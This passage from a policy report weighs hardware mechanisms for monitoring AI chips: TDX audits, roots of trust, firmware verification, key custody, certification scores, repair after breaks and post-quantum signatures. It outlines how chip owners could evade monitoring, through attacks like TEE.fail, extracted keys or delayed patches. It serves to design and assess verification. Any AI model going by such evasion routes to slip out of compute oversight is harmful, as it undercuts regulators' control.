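The audit of Intel's TDX, one of the protected environments that TEE.fail later defeated, shows how much a good review can find. Google and Intel examined the first version before its release. According to SecurityWeek, they spent nine months on the audit, considered 81 potential attack vectors and found ten defects. Google Project Zero (2023) classes all ten as confirmed vulnerabilities.

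Google later reviewed version 1.5 with a test machine and help from AI models. Intel's *Safeguarding Foundational Technologies* reports that this review found five vulnerabilities and 35 other weaknesses, bugs and possible improvements. One of the five would have let a cloud company's software take complete control of a customer's protected machine. Google had also run two standard code-analysis programs, which found little. In a separate review of the same version, Intel and Microsoft described at least six vulnerabilities.

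The three reviews found about 20 vulnerabilities, and more were found later. In August 2026 Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* announced TDX flaws that could let someone in control of the server bypass attestation checks or decrypt protected memory. All this work has made TDX safer, and few products have had as much scrutiny. But a regulator could not have concluded from any one review that no serious flaws remained. The reviewers also concentrated on attacks through software, so they were not looking for attacks like TEE.fail.

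Counting known flaws is also a poor way to compare products, because a product that nobody has examined has no known flaws. Intel (2026) advertises that AMD reported 77% more vulnerabilities in its confidential computing firmware from 2023 to 2025 than Intel did. AMD's firmware may have more flaws, or people may have searched it harder.

Ansari notes that FlexHEG's designers recommend OpenTitan or Caliptra for the guarantee processor. Both are open-source designs for a root of trust, so anyone, including a government, could study them without asking Nvidia for its secrets. Google and several partners started OpenTitan as a complete security chip, while AMD, Google, Microsoft and Nvidia developed Caliptra as a block to build into larger chips. If Nvidia put Caliptra in an accelerator, the government would still need to know how the rest of the chip connected to it. At Supermicro, a root of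 trust failed to catch altered firmware because it checked only the first stage of start-up.

Mathematical proofs can rule out whole classes of error, as the work on attested TLS showed, but only for the attacker and the properties that the model includes.

### From the plans to the finished chip

Even a perfect design is useful only if the factory builds the device to match it. Brotz suggests checking equipment at every stage of development. Experts would first compare the circuit diagram with the list of agreed functions. Once they trusted the diagram, they would compare the next stage with it, and so on through to the finished device.

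Some of these comparisons are exact. If experts have a trusted copy of a program, they can reject another copy that differs by a single bit. Others are functional, because two stages, such as a circuit diagram and the physical layout of a board, look different even when they do the same thing. Functional comparisons leave more room for doubt, and Brotz notes that many of the necessary tools are still research projects or do not exist.

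He proposes testing the tools by having one team secretly alter some designs and another try to tell them from the unaltered ones. The imaging test that found 37 of 40 changes worked this way, though on chips much simpler than an AI accelerator.

Firmware is easier in principle, because experts can copy it without destroying anything. If the maker publishes its source code and the exact tools that turn the code into a program, outsiders can repeat the process and compute the hash of the result. They can then compare the hash with the measurement in the chip's attestation:

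H(*firmware that outsiders built*) = *measurement that the chip signed*

A match would show that the chip had started the published code, provided that its attestation key was safe. Much of the H100's firmware is currently closed, so a verifier can confirm that the chip runs code Nvidia approved without knowing what that code is.

Britain's experience with Huawei suggests that even a willing company may find it hard to show that the code inspectors examine is the code its equipment runs. In 2010 Huawei opened a centre in Britain where staff examined its telephone equipment for security flaws, under an arrangement with the government. In 2018 the centre's oversight board reported that the staff could not match the source code they had examined to the programs running in British networks, which meant that years of reading the code had provided less assurance than it seemed to.

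### Who holds the keys

Experts would need to know where each attestation key came from and whether anyone had a copy. The safest arrangement is for the chip to generate its own key and release only the public half. Witnesses could also compare the number of chips that leave the factory with the number of keys the maker certifies. If the factory shipped 1,000,000 chips and the maker certified 1,000,050 keys, someone might hold 50 keys that belong to no chip.

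ICANN, the organisation that keeps the master signing key for the internet's naming system, has set a precedent for outside scrutiny by inviting volunteers from different countries to the ceremonies where staff use the key and by publishing recordings. Outsiders can verify much less about Intel's arrangements for TDX, because a foreign regulator has no way to confirm how well the company protects its own copies of processors' root secrets.

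### How certificates grade attacks

Two certification schemes already give governments some evidence about how hard a device is to attack. Under Common Criteria, which many countries recognise, laboratories try to break a product and score every successful attack. An attack scores higher the more time, expertise, inside knowledge, access and equipment it requires. An attack by an owner who followed the published TEE.fail method would score roughly as follows on the scheme's general scale.

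| Factor | What the owner needs | Points |
|---|---|---|
| Time | Up to a week | 1 |
| Expertise | An expert | 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public information | 0 |
| Access | Unlimited, since the server is the owner's | 0 |
| Equipment | Specialised | 4 |
| Total | | 11 |

To earn the top grade, a product must resist every attack that scores less than 25, so this product would fail by a wide margin. Monitoring an owner is so difficult partly because an owner's attack scores no points for access, while breaking into someone else's guarded data centre could add ten.

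Publishing a design has a similar effect, because an attack that needs a maker's most closely guarded information scores 11 extra points, which disappear once the information is public. FlexHEG's designers would then have to reach the top grade through the other factors. This is a fair test, because a state might obtain the plans anyway. But the scale puts all scores of 25 or more in a single class, so even the top grade doesn't show that a chip could resist a state.

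Under the American standard FIPS 140-3, which covers devices that store keys, laboratories instead check each device against a list of requirements at one of four levels. For physical security, tampering must leave visible evidence at level 2. At level 3 the device must erase its keys when someone opens a cover, and at level 4 it must detect penetration from any direction. The IBM card that protected banks' PINs had the top rating under an earlier version of this standard, but the attack through its software still succeeded.

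Both schemes certify a particular version of a product, which is awkward when the product needs frequent security fixes. Google Cloud issued eight bulletins about flaws affecting Intel's and AMD's protected machines between February 2024 and August 2026, about one every four months. If a regulator accepted only certified firmware, owners might have to wait for a new certificate before they could install an urgent fix. Accepting any update from the maker would avoid that delay, but owners would soon be running firmware that had not been certified.

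Paying teams to attack the hardware could provide evidence that certificates don't. A regulator could give several teams the full plans, a hundred chips each and a large reward for any forged report. If every team had failed after two years, that would be a good sign that the hardware can resist attackers, but only those with similar resources. The teams should also attack the whole installation, including the cooling, cables and repair procedures, because owners will look for the weakest part.

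### Repair after a break

Some of the tools for repair already exist. In February 2025, after finding a flaw in AMD's processors, Google published the minimum firmware versions that contained the fix. Each machine's attestation includes these version numbers, so customers could check that Google had updated the server they were renting. A regulator could use the same method to reject reports from machines with older firmware.

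Google wanted to fix its servers and had done so before it told customers, but an owner who wants to evade monitoring would rather keep the flaw. The regulator would have to specify in its plan how many days owners had to update, what would happen to those who missed the deadline, and who would visit machines that could not be updated remotely.

Discovering a break also casts doubt on a chip's earlier reports. Suppose an inspector discovers in December that an owner has extracted a chip's key, and the last physical inspection was in January. The regulator can revoke the key at once, but any report since January might be false. If the chip was used in a large training run, the regulator might have to reopen its conclusions about the finished model. An update couldn't fix some breaks, such as when researchers copied the permanent secret from AMD's Milan processors. The plan would then have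 to cover replacing the hardware, including who would pay for it.

### Chips that outlive their cryptography

A monitor has to remain secure for as long as the chip is in use. CNAS estimates that development would take 18 months to four years, and Ansari adds four years for the mechanisms to spread widely. If work began in December 2026 and owners used each chip for five years, chips made once the mechanisms were widespread would be in use until sometime between mid-2037 and the end of 2039. Their designers now have to choose cryptography that will remain secure until then.

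Many current devices use elliptic-curve signatures, which a sufficiently large quantum computer could forge. NIST's *Transition to Post-Quantum Cryptography Standards* (2024), a draft plan, would disallow them after 2035, when chips of this generation would still be in use. A verifier could respond by refusing all attestations that use these signatures. Secure boot is harder to fix, because a chip may store its maker's public key in circuitry that nobody can change. An attacker who worked out the matching private key could sign malicious firmware, and the chip would accept it. Ansari notes that Petrie's off-switch combines elliptic-curve circuits with permanent keys, although Petrie also recommends adding other types of check.

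The leading replacements rely on problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. The US standards are ML-KEM, for agreeing on secret keys, and ML-DSA, for signatures. Intel says it was the first CPU maker to build in cryptography meant to resist attacks by quantum computers.

The newer standards could also turn out to have weaknesses, so relying on a single type of signature would be risky. A chip could accept firmware only if it carried two types, such as ML-DSA and SLH-DSA, a hash-based NIST standard whose security, unlike ML-DSA's, does not depend on lattices. An attacker would then have to break both. If each had a 10% chance of failing during the chip's life and the failures were independent, the chance that both would fail would be 1%. The main drawback is size. A common hash-based signature takes up 7,856 bytes, compared with 64 for a typical elliptic-curve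 one. The extra size is trivial for a firmware update, but it would matter for an off-switch with thousands of tiny circuits that each check their own licences.

### Questions that remain open

O'Gara and colleagues listed open problems after a workshop in August 2024 with researchers from hardware security, machine learning and policy. The first is how to protect the mechanisms against tampering, possibly by states. They also ask how to protect owners' trade secrets, how to prevent governments from using the mechanisms for surveillance, and how one mechanism could work across many types of chip and network. Other open questions are how much it would cost and how much it would reduce performance and add delay.

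The nuclear research is most useful on secrecy, because an information barrier is an example of equipment that releases one agreed fact and nothing else. It is less useful on how to verify many kinds of hardware at different sites. Britain and Norway concluded that verification equipment depends heavily on the treaty and the site, and that a general-purpose device might be unusable in practice. An AI regulator would need to cover several makers' accelerators in data centres with different networks, and each combination might need its own review.

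Nobody has settled how much confidence is enough. After the 2009 exercise, Norway and the United Kingdom accepted that inspectors "will never be 100 per cent confident". O'Gara and colleagues suggest that governments might need extremely high confidence before relaxing export controls in return for monitoring. A much weaker mechanism could be useful if officials kept the controls and used its reports only to choose which data centres to visit.
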